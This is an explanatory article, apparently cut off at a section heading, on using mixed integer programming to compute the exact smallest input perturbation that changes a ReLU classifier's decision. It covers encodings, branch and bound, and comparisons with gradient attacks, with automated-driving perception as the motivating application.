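# Mixed integer programming for computing the largest perturbation a neural network tolerates, and its use in automated driving safety

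## Adversarial perturbations and the optimisation tools used to bound them

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image or the readings of several distance sensors, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers that makes the network return a different class. Automated vehicles rely on neural networks to perceive the road. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, trajectory prediction and lane segmentation among the tasks that such perturbations threaten.

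Anyone who puts a classifier into a vehicle has reason to ask about the smallest change to its input that can alter its output. For a widely used family of networks, mixed integer programming can give the exact answer. A mixed integer program (MIP) is an optimisation problem in which some variables must take whole-number values. Operations researchers have used MIPs for decades, for instance to plan production or schedule crews, and commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi handle them routinely. A MIP whose objective and constraints are all linear is usually called a mixed integer linear program (MILP).

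### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which returns its input z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer has one neuron per class, whose output is the score for that class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Verification starts after training has set the weights, so they are constants and only the input varies.

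Many classifiers convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In an example from *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017), the scores −1, 2 and 3 become the probabilities 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so an analysis of only which class ranks highest can use the scores directly and omit the exponential, which linear constraints cannot express.

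A network whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs is a piecewise linear function. Its input space divides into regions with flat sides, and the network is linear within each region. This property makes it possible to analyse ReLU networks with linear and integer programming. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys this connection at length.

Calling a change "small" requires a measure of its size, called a norm. Let the input be a = (a₁, …, a_d) and the changed input be a + ε. The L1 norm of ε is the sum of the absolute changes to all the components, |ε₁| + … + |ε_d|. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single component, max |εᵢ|.

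Suppose a vehicle has two forward distance sensors with readings x₁ and x₂ in metres, and a toy network with two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 10) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 10). The score for "continue" is h₁ + h₂ and the score for "brake" is always 6. With readings of 14 and 15 metres, the scores are 9 and 6, so the vehicle continues. The scores become equal if the readings fall by a total of 3 metres. The smallest change that achieves this is 3 metres in the L1 norm, whether one sensor has the whole error or both share it. In the L-infinity norm it is 1.5 metres, because both readings can fall by 1.5 metres. If the data sheet limits each sensor's error separately, that limit should be compared with the L-infinity figure.

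The choice of norm also determines what the smallest harmful change looks like. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's output from red traffic light to green. The change is tiny in L1, relative to the whole image, but large in L-infinity. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, minimised the L1 change needed to make a network misread handwritten digits. When they let pixels vary freely, altering two or three well-chosen pixels was enough. When they also capped the change to each pixel at 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the solution had to spread over more pixels.

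### Attacks, proofs and exact values

An attack searches for a harmful change to an input. Most attacks follow the gradient of the network's scores, step by step, towards an input with a different class. If an attack finds a harmful change, the smallest one can be no larger. A failed attack does not rule out a harmful change, since another attack might find one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood every attack they tried, only for others to break them with a new one.

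An attack gives an upper limit on the smallest harmful change, and a proof gives a lower limit. In the two-sensor example, an attacker who considers only pushing the first reading down to 10 metres finds a harmful change of 4 metres, so the smallest harmful change is at most 4 metres. Each metre of total error lowers the "continue" score by at most one, and the gap between the scores is three, so the smallest harmful change is at least 3 metres. An error of exactly 3 metres produces a tie, which brings the upper limit down to 3 metres as well. An exact method searches for both attacks and proofs, and finishes when the best attack and the best proof give the same limit.

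Tjeng and colleagues used MILP to find the exact share of MNIST test images of handwritten digits that a network can be made to misclassify by changing each pixel by up to 0.1. The share was 4.38%, including images that the network gets wrong without any change. A strong gradient attack succeeded on 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof method could guarantee only that the share was no higher than 5.82%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the attack had therefore missed 27 vulnerable images, and the earlier proofs had failed to clear 144 safe ones. The attack did worse when larger changes were allowed. For a network trained to withstand changes of 0.4, it found 39.22% of the images vulnerable, while the true share was 48.98%.

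Proven lower bounds can be just as loose. Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact smallest distortion with the lower bounds from several faster methods on small networks without special training. Under the L-infinity norm, the best of these bounds was less than half the true value. An engineer relying on that bound would reject a network twice as robust as the specification required.

The literature has several names for the largest perturbation a network tolerates. Tjeng and colleagues call it the minimum adversarial distortion. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call it the maximal safe radius, the distance from the input to the nearest point where the decision changes. The maximum tolerated perturbation and the minimum adversarial perturbation are the same quantity. If the smallest harmful change has size 3, then every change smaller than 3 is harmless, and 3 is the largest limit for which that holds,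 although a change of exactly 3 may do harm. Papers differ in the set of inputs they consider. Most bounds concern one given input, whereas the "maximum resilience" of Cheng and colleagues is a single bound for every input that the network assigns to a class with a set degree of confidence.

### Linear programs, relaxation and branch and bound

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function of real-valued variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle even large linear programs efficiently. Yes-or-no decisions can be represented by binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. In a neural network, a binary variable indicates whether a ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program.

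The problem is hard because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Every known MILP algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. A different formalism would not remove the obstacle, because Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In practice, relaxation and branch and bound let solvers run far faster than the worst case.

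A relaxation replaces a problem with an easier one that keeps every true solution and allows others, so its minimum is equal to or lower than the true minimum. If the relaxed minimum is safe, the true one is too. For a ReLU, the standard relaxation is a triangle. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses it to approximate whole networks. If the input z lies between −2 and 2, the true output follows a bent line from (−2, 0) through (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the relaxation allows every point in the triangle with those corners. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can be anything from 0 to 1. Allowing the binary variable to take fractional values gives the same triangle.

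A network with one input x between −2 and 2 shows how the relaxation can produce a false alarm and how splitting the problem into cases removes it. Suppose one class has the score h₁ = max(0, x) and the other has the score h₂ = max(0, 2x). In the actual network, h₂ is never less than h₁. But the relaxation allows h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 at x = 0, which gives a possible shortfall of 1. Splitting on the state of the first neuron produces two cases. If x is zero or less, h₁ is exactly 0 and h₂ cannot be smaller. If x is zero or more, h₁ is exactly x and h₂ is at least 2x. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

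Branch and bound carries out this procedure systematically. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced it at the London School of Economics in 1960 for general integer problems. In a minimisation, the solver first computes a relaxed minimum. If that does not solve the problem, it picks a binary variable, creates a subproblem for each of its values and bounds each subproblem with a new relaxation. It discards a subproblem if the relaxation has no solution or if the bound is no better than the best true solution found so far, and it splits the others again. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that the final result is exact because a ReLU with a fixed state is linear and contributes no relaxation error of its own. The running time depends heavily on which neurons the solver splits first.

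Throughout the search, the solver tracks the value of the best feasible solution found so far and the lowest bound among the open subproblems. When the solver is looking for the smallest harmful perturbation, the first value is the size of an attack it has found, and the second is a proven lower limit on the size of any harmful perturbation. The true minimum always lies between the two, even if the user stops the search early. The search can often stop before the two values meet. *E-Globe* (2026) bounds the smallest margin by which the correct class can lead, and stops as soon as the upper bound is negative, which yields a counterexample, or the lower bound is positive, which certifies the input.

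A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the class. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input wrongly, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a certificate or a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers use only a relaxation and may return "unknown". They are fast, and a relaxation is enough for many inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes how current complete tools run an incomplete method first and split the problem only where that method raises a false alarm.

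A complete verifier is certain to settle a case only if it has enough time. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, Tjeng and colleagues could place the share of vulnerable images for one network of only 500 ReLUs no more precisely than between 14.36% and 30.81%. A longer limit usually settles more cases, but a complete verifier under any time limit is in effect incomplete. The annual competition for these tools therefore scores a timeout the same as an answer of "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives no points for either, ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, and deducts 150 points for a wrong result. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound computations on graphics processors with branch and bound, and also uses a MIP formulation for smaller networks.

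### The work of 2017 and 2018

Researchers applied most of these ideas to neural networks within about a year. Several groups, some unaware of one another, formulated ReLU networks as MIPs in 2017, and several of the papers appeared in journals and proceedings in 2018. Two other projects applied logic solvers to the same networks, and the groups did not all want to compute the same thing.

Logic solvers were the first of these tools to be used in a real safety application. A SAT solver determines whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and an SMT solver extends this to formulas that contain, for example, arithmetic on real numbers. Katz and colleagues at Stanford built a solver called Reluplex to prove or refute properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each.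 They proved, for instance, that the prototype always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that for certain inputs small perturbations don't change the advice. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU definition, corrects them one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when corrections keep failing.

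Ehlers built the second logic-based tool, Planet, from a SAT solver and a linear programming solver. It was meant to check any linear condition on a network's inputs and outputs, including for networks with max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image recognition. Ehlers had in mind safety cases for self-driving cars, where one would define a range of obstacle appearances and check that the network detects them all.

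Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) used MIP in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, and also started from a yes-or-no question: can the network ever produce a given output from a given set of inputs? They tested a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Within a range of states where the pole leans right, they searched for one in which the controller did not strongly prefer pushing right. Gurobi found no such state. Because their encoding is equivalent to the network, this means that none exists in that range, subject to the solver's numerical tolerances.

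*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presents Sherlock, a tool that computes the full range of a network's output, for example to rule out a throttle command beyond a car's rated limit. Sherlock alternates between a gradient search, which raises the output as far as it can, and a MILP, which checks whether any input produces an output that exceeds that value by more than a chosen tolerance. If so, the search resumes from that input; otherwise, the maximum is known to within the tolerance.

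Fischetti and Jo came from operations research and wanted to know whether a standard solver could handle mixed integer models of neural networks. They computed the images that most strongly activate a given neuron, and the smallest L1 changes that make a network classify one digit as another by a 20% margin in score. The solver took seconds or minutes on networks with a few dozen hidden neurons, and an hour or more on two networks with 104 and 186.

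Cheng and colleagues, at the fortiss institute in Munich, sought a classifier's maximum resilience, which is a property of the classifier as a whole. They wanted to divide the work of vehicle design, since if the network tolerates a total sensor error up to some bound, the sensor engineers can work to that bound without knowing anything about the network. Tjeng and colleagues, at MIT, wanted to compare defences fairly, so they needed the exact size of the smallest adversarial distortion for individual inputs and the exact share of inputs that were vulnerable.

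Researchers disagreed from the start about whether logic or integer programming was the better approach. Katz and colleagues reported that general-purpose solvers, including linear programming solvers, could not handle their networks. Lomuscio and Maganti replied that this comparison used an inefficient encoding and that their own easily handled more than 500 ReLUs, but they could not test the claim directly because the ACAS Xu data were not yet public. Tjeng and colleagues later found that their MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest L-infinity distortions for digit images. They took the Reluplex timings from another group's paper, so different hardware may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of a hundred. Their largest network had more than 100,000 ReLUs.

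## Writing a network as constraints and finding the smallest harmful change to one input

A MILP solver accepts only linear constraints, though it can require some variables to be whole numbers, so the whole network must be written in that form before the search can start. Most of the network is already linear. The weighted sum before each activation function is a linear equation. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the same holds for convolutions, which apply one small set of weights across an entire image, for the shortcut connections in residual networks and, once training has ended, for batch normalisation. The parts that are not linear are the activation functions, the pooling units that take a maximum, and the softmax at the output.

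### Encoding a ReLU

Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and y = max(0, z) the output. Suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l, which is negative, and an upper bound u, which is positive. The encoding needs one binary variable a and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, the inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, and since y ≥ 0, y must be 0. The inequality y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, and the last inequality reduces to z ≥ l, which already holds. With a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, this case requires z ≥ 0, and y ≤ u adds no further restriction. At z = 0 the solver may choose either value of a, but both give y = 0.

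If l = −2, u = 3, and an input produces z = −1, then setting a = 1 would require y to be at least 0 and at most −1, which is impossible. The solver therefore has to set a = 0, which makes the output 0, the correct value.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the equivalence in both directions: every true pair of z and y satisfies the constraints for some value of a, and every solution of the constraints is a true pair. Repeating the encoding for each neuron therefore describes the whole network exactly, provided every l and u is valid. Bounds wider than necessary keep the encoding exact but slow the solver down. If a bound is too narrow, the solver can miss harmful inputs. For example, if z can reach 5 but the model contains u = 3, the constraints exclude every input for which z exceeds 3, and the solver may certify a network whose only weakness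 lies among those inputs. Verifiers get valid bounds by passing the range of the inputs forward through the layers.

Operations researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that lets a binary variable switch an inequality off. Here l and u serve as those constants. Cheng and colleagues use a single M for each neuron, which is equivalent to setting l = −M and u = M. Their encoding is also exact, but its relaxation is looser when the range of z is asymmetric around zero, such as −1 to 20.

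Some neurons need no binary variable. If u is zero or less, the neuron is off for every input under consideration, so y = 0. If l is zero or more, the neuron is always on and y = z. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable and the rest unstable. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which traces many of today's verification algorithms back to this MIP formulation, also uses binary variables only for unstable neurons. Since each binary variable can double the number of cases, a large network with few unstable neurons may be easier to verify than a small one with many. Stability depends on the set of inputs. A neuron that is on for some camera images and off for others may well stay in one state for every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph.

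### Max-pooling, softmax and the arctangent

A max-pooling unit returns the largest of its inputs x₁, …, x_m. Tjeng and colleagues give each input a binary variable aᵢ and require exactly one of these variables to be 1. They add y ≥ xᵢ for every input, so that y is at least the maximum, and a second inequality,

y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ is the lower bound on xᵢ and Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. If aᵢ = 1, the inequality reduces to y ≤ xᵢ, so y equals xᵢ. If aᵢ = 0, the right-hand side is at least Uᵢ, and some other input supplies the maximum, so the inequality has no effect.

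The bounds on a unit's inputs often rule out some of them as the maximum. Suppose a unit takes the maximum of four inputs with the ranges 0 to 1, 0.2 to 0.5, 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4. The third input is always at least 0.6, so the second and fourth can never be the maximum. The solver only has to choose between the first and third.

Cheng and colleagues instead build a four-way maximum from nested two-way maximums. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) use the identity max(x, y) = max(0, x − y) + y to write the two-way maximum with a ReLU, so a tool that handles only ReLUs can also handle max-pooling.

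The exponential in the softmax also drops out when a property concerns the ratio between two probabilities, and not only their order. Let sᵢ and sⱼ be the scores of two classes and pᵢ and pⱼ their probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so pᵢ ≥ α·pⱼ means that exp(sᵢ) ≥ α·exp(sⱼ). Taking logarithms gives

pᵢ ≥ α·pⱼ exactly when sᵢ − sⱼ ≥ ln α,

for any positive constant α. The scores 2 and 3 in the earlier softmax example differ by 1. The higher class is therefore at least twice as probable as the lower, because ln 2 is about 0.69, but not three times as probable, because ln 3 is about 1.10.

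The rule sets a minimum ratio between the probability of one class and that of each other class, so the probability it guarantees depends on the number of classes. If one of c classes is at least α times as probable as each of the others, its probability is at least α/(α + c − 1), and no higher minimum is guaranteed. For α = 25, this minimum is 25/26, or about 0.96, with two classes, and 25/34, or about 0.74, with ten classes, as in digit recognition. Cheng and colleagues write that α = 25 restricts the analysis to inputs with a probability above 0.95, which is right for two classes but not for ten. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.95 with ten classes requires an α of at least 171.

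The arctangent, an S-shaped activation function in some older networks, is curved, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces it exactly. Cheng and colleagues replace arctan(v), for v between −1 and 1, with the quadratic expression (π/4)·v + 0.273·v·(1 − |v|), whose error stays below 0.0038. At v = 0.5 it gives 0.461, against a true value of 0.464. For v outside that range, they use the identity arctan(v) + arctan(1/v) = π/2 for positive v and −π/2 for negative v. They represent 1/v, which lies inside the range, with a new variable w and the constraint v·w = 1. The products of variables make this a mixed integer quadratically constrained problem, which is harder to solve than a MILP.

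The approximation yields only a lower bound on the smallest harmful change, whereas a ReLU network can be encoded exactly. For the bound to hold, the model has to allow every output within the error margin of the quadratic expression, which makes it a relaxation of the true network. Every change below the bound is harmless, but the network may tolerate larger ones, and the "harmful" input that the solver returns may be harmless to the real network.

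### Two queries about one input

Once the network is written as constraints, the main unknown is the changed input x′. Tjeng and colleagues give the solver two queries.

One query is an optimisation. Given an input x with a known true label, it finds the closest input x′ that the network does not assign that label. The distance from x to x′ is the minimum adversarial distortion of x. The other query checks whether any change in a fixed set, such as all changes of L-infinity size up to 0.1, causes a misclassification. If the constraints have no solution, the network is robust at x to these changes. The share of test inputs at which the network is robust is the adversarial accuracy, and the remaining share is the adversarial error. In both queries, the changed input must also be valid. For example, each pixel must stay between 0 and 1.

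The condition "does not assign to that label" means that some rival class scores at least as high as the true one. A solver can handle all rivals together through the encoding of the maximum, or take them one at a time. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, solve a separate MILP for each rival, nine for a ten-class network, and keep the smallest distance. An analyst can also restrict the rivals to a target set. For a traffic-light classifier, the search could cover changes that turn red into green but not those that turn red into amber.

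The L-infinity and L1 distances involve absolute values, which are not linear, but linear constraints can represent them because the solver minimises the distance. For the L-infinity norm, the model has one extra variable t and, for every input component j, the two constraints t ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and t ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ. These make t at least as large as every change, so minimising t makes it equal to the largest change. For the L1 norm, each component has its own variable dⱼ with the same two constraints, and the solver minimises the sum of the dⱼ. Neither norm adds a binary variable. The Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, so it needs a solver for mixed integer quadratic programs.

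Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, which required them to write each absolute value as a ReLU, using |x| = max(0, 2x) − x. For a digit image, this added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network that had fewer than 100. Their L1 experiments usually took longer than their L-infinity ones.

Carlini and colleagues also show how repeated yes-or-no queries can replace the optimisation. An attack first supplies an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful change, and the lower limit starts at zero. Reluplex then checks whether a harmful input exists within the radius midway between the two limits. If one exists, the upper limit drops to the midpoint, and if none exists, the lower limit rises to it. They repeated this until the limits were less than 0.001 apart. For an ordinary network, the initial upper limit averaged about 0.04 to 0.06 in L-infinity distance, so about six tests were enough.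 In L1 distance it was about 7.6, and the search needed about thirteen tests.

Testing a fixed radius is usually much easier than solving the full optimisation, because the radius narrows the range of every neuron and leaves fewer of them unstable. The full optimisation starts without a radius, so the bounds l and u must hold for all valid inputs unless an attack has already supplied an upper limit.

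### A network with two neurons, worked out in full

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The current class leads its only rival by the margin g = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1. At the input (0.6, 0.2), h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0, so g = 0.3. The decision changes when g ≤ 0, counting a tie as a change.

Both weighted sums lie between −1 and 1 over the whole input range, so l = −1 and u = 1 for each neuron. The program for the L-infinity norm minimises t subject to these constraints:

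- t ≥ x₁ − 0.6, t ≥ 0.6 − x₁, t ≥ x₂ − 0.2 and t ≥ 0.2 − x₂
- h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₁ ≤ a₁ and h₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a₁
- h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1, h₂ ≤ a₂ and h₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ − a₂
- h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0.1
- x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, a₁ and a₂ equal to 0 or 1

Two binary variables have four combinations, and fixing any one of them leaves an ordinary linear program. With h₁ on and h₂ off, the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, which reaches zero when x₁ − x₂ falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Lowering x₁ by 0.15 and raising x₂ by 0.15 achieves this. The L1 norm of the change is 0.3, however the reduction is split between the two inputs.

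With both neurons on, the margin is 1.9 − x₁ − 3x₂, so x₁ + 3x₂ has to rise from 1.2 to 1.9 for the margin to reach zero. Raising both inputs by the same amount raises this sum by four times that amount, so a change of 0.7/4 = 0.175 in each is enough. In the L1 norm, the smallest change is entirely in x₂, because it has the larger coefficient, and its size is 0.7/3, or about 0.233.

If h₁ is off, the margin is negative whatever the value of h₂, so the minimum is just the distance to the nearest such input. The table gives the results for all four cases, with an input that attains each minimum.

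| h₁ | h₂ | Condition for a changed decision | Smallest L-infinity change | Smallest L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1 | 0.150 at (0.45, 0.35) | 0.300 at (0.3, 0.2) |
| on | on | x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1.9 | 0.175 at (0.775, 0.375) | 0.233 at (0.6, 0.433) |
| off | off | always met | 0.200 at (0.4, 0.4) | 0.400 at (0.2, 0.2) |
| off | on | always met | 0.300 at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.400 at (0.5, 0.5) |

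The minimum adversarial distortion is 0.15 in the L-infinity norm, with h₁ on and h₂ off, and about 0.233 in the L1 norm, with both neurons on. The activation pattern at the minimum depends on the norm, so a solver cannot reuse the list of cases it discarded for one norm when solving for the other. Each norm's best change is also larger than the minimum in the other norm, since the best L-infinity change measures 0.3 in the L1 norm and the best L1 change measures 0.233 in the L-infinity norm.

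For an input with d components, the L1 minimum is between 1 and d times the L-infinity minimum. Here, that places it between 0.15 and 0.3. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the upper bound is 784 times the lower, so the range is too wide to be of much use.

A solver can find the smallest perturbation without checking all four cases. It starts with the relaxation, in which a₁ and a₂ may take fractional values. At the original input, the relaxed h₂ can be as large as 0.4, although its true value is 0, and the relaxed margin is then 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.5. The relaxation therefore allows the decision to change with no perturbation, so the first lower bound is zero. The solver then splits on a₂. With a₂ = 0, the relaxed minimum is 0.15, and the actual network changes its decision at the input (0.45, 0.35), so this is a valid attack. With a₂ = 1, the relaxed minimum is 0.175, which is larger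 than 0.15, so the solver discards this case and stops without splitting on a₁.

A yes-or-no query about a fixed radius can be easier still. Within an L-infinity radius of 0.1, x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.2 and 0.6, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 stays between −0.4 and 0. Both neurons are stable, so the program has no binary variables, and the margin is at least 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. At a radius of 0.16, the range of x₁ + x₂ − 1 extends to 0.12, so the second neuron becomes unstable and needs a binary variable.

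### Stronger encodings of the same network

The very loose first bound in the example comes partly from the encoding. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the four ReLU inequalities are the best possible for a neuron with a single input variable. They are not the best possible when the neuron takes a weighted sum of several inputs, because the encoding uses only the value of the sum and not the individual inputs that produced it.

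Their example is the neuron y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the relaxation allows y = 0.25, but the neuron outputs 0 for every permitted x₁ when x₂ = 0. The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x₂ holds for every permitted input and its true output, and adding it to the model removes the false point. With more inputs, the error can grow without limit. For a neuron that adds up an even number n of inputs, each between −c and c, at some points the tightest possible relaxation gives exactly 0 while the standard one allows c·n/2.

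In the two-neuron network above, the corresponding inequality is h₂ ≤ x₂. Adding it lowers the largest relaxed value of h₂ at the original input from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the relaxed margin from −0.5 to −0.1. This is still below the true margin of 0.3, so the solver would have to split, but it would start from a much closer bound.

All of this affects only the time needed to reach the exact answer, which the binary variables guarantee in any case. Anderson and colleagues add such inequalities only where the current relaxed solution violates them, and finding a violated one takes time proportional to the neuron's number of inputs. On verification problems for digit classifiers, a few rounds of adding inequalities cut Gurobi's solving time by orders of magnitude.

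Stronger relaxations do not always speed up solving, however, because they make each linear program larger. *FormuEvo* (2026) reports an example from the travelling salesman problem. The expert formulation with the tightest relaxation solved none of 100 hard instances within ten minutes, while a weaker, more compact one solved all of them.

In *FormuEvo*, a language model proposes formulations and revises them using solver statistics. One of its test problems is finding the minimum L1 distortion of a neural network, with the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues as the standard. The best formulation it discovered cut the average solving time from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds and solved 86 of 100 instances within ten minutes, up from 71. Almost a decade after the first MIP encodings of ReLU networks, rewriting the constraints still made solving about three times faster, with no change to the network or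 the solver. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that the most capable verifiers no longer rely on compact MILP encodings alone.

### How close attacks come to the exact answer

Exact answers let us measure how good attacks are, and the two-neuron network shows how an attack can find a larger change than necessary. At (0.6, 0.2) the neuron h₂ is off, so it doesn't affect the gradient of the margin. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ therefore reduce the margin at the same rate at first, and the gradient doesn't indicate which will succeed with the smaller change. Lowering x₁ takes a change of 0.3. Raising x₂ takes only 0.233, because h₂ turns on when x₂ reaches 0.4 and the margin then falls three times as fast.

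Carlini and colleagues made the first such measurements on a trained network in 2017. They took ten images of digits and, for each, looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine other labels. Their attack, one of the strongest then available, came within about 12% of the minimum on average in the L-infinity cases that Reluplex could finish. In many cases, though, the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found. In the worst cases they examined, the gradient had at first led away from the nearest harmful input. Restarting the attack from random nearby points did not help much, but taking a small step toward the true optimum did.

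They also used the exact distances to evaluate adversarial training, a defence in which the network trains on attacked inputs. On the 35 cases that Reluplex settled for both networks, the average minimum distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result for those inputs, a guarantee that most defences at the time lacked. The result covers only a handful of images and a network with 72 hidden neurons.

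Tjeng and colleagues then computed the first exact adversarial error of MNIST classifiers over a full test set. The gap between the error found by the gradient attack and the exact error is small at a radius of 0.1 and grows steadily until it is wide at 0.4. The four networks below have the same architecture, and each was trained against changes of the stated size.

| L-infinity radius | Error without any change | Error found by the attack | Exact adversarial error |
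|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

The totals include images that the network misclassifies even without alteration, which makes the attack look better than it is. Among the vulnerable images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered, the attack missed about 11% at a radius of 0.1 and about 43% at 0.4.

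Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by their minimum adversarial distortion and found that the attack nearly always succeeded when the distortion was small, but that its success rate dropped sharply as the distortion approached the permitted radius. The attack starts at a random point within the radius and follows the gradient, so it succeeds only if that point lies in a region from which the gradient leads to a harmful input. Such regions are likely to be small when the nearest harmful input is almost at the edge of the permitted set. Networks trained against larger changes were also harder to attack at the same distortion, so the radius alone does not explain the trend. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that a developer could train a network so that many of its minimum distortions lie just inside the test radius, which would make it appear robust under attack while it was still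 vulnerable.

In a later and larger comparison, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) found attacks to be more accurate. They ran seven attacks on each of about 2,250 images from MNIST and as many from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and compared the smallest distance found for each image with the exact distance from the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. On average, the attacks overestimated the minimum L-infinity distortion by about 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. The error was also predictable, since a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact ones. The whole study took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. A faster version of the seven attacks was almost as accurate and took about eight hours on a single desktop machine.

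Marro and Lombardi conclude that a good set of attacks can serve as a practical estimate where proofs take too much computation. That seems right for ranking networks, or for a first impression of how much sensor error a network can tolerate. The argument is weaker for deciding whether a particular input is safe at a particular radius. Overestimating the smallest harmful distortion by 4% doesn't matter if the true value is twice the radius, but if the true value is 2% below the radius, the same error makes a vulnerable input appear safe. Tjeng and colleagues found that attacks missed vulnerable inputs in just these close cases.

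The averages also leave out the cases the solver could not finish, about 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. Nobody knows how the attacks did on those cases, which may well be the hardest. The networks were small too, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of ordinary images correctly.

Problems with a test radius close to the exact radius are also difficult for today's verifiers. Troxell and colleagues use the MILP to compute an input's exact radius and then set the test radius just below it, so they know the correct answer in advance. With ten minutes per problem, five leading verifiers each answered between 19 and 27 of 31 such problems correctly. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the annual competition, answered 19 correctly.

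## A bound for every input of a class: maximum resilience

The minimum adversarial distortion describes a network at one input. A vehicle on the road receives inputs that nobody has seen in advance, and a solver that needs minutes for each of them cannot keep up with a sensor. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, add that a safety analysis may have to cover the next few seconds of driving, whose inputs do not exist yet. Researchers call a guarantee for the surroundings of one input local robustness, and a guarantee for all inputs global robustness. (The "global" in *E-Globe* refers to the global optimum of a search around one input, which is still local robustness.)

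No useful classifier can give the same class to every pair of inputs within a small distance of each other, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. In 2017, Cheng and colleagues therefore used a global requirement that counts only the inputs that the network classifies with some confidence.

### The roles of α and k

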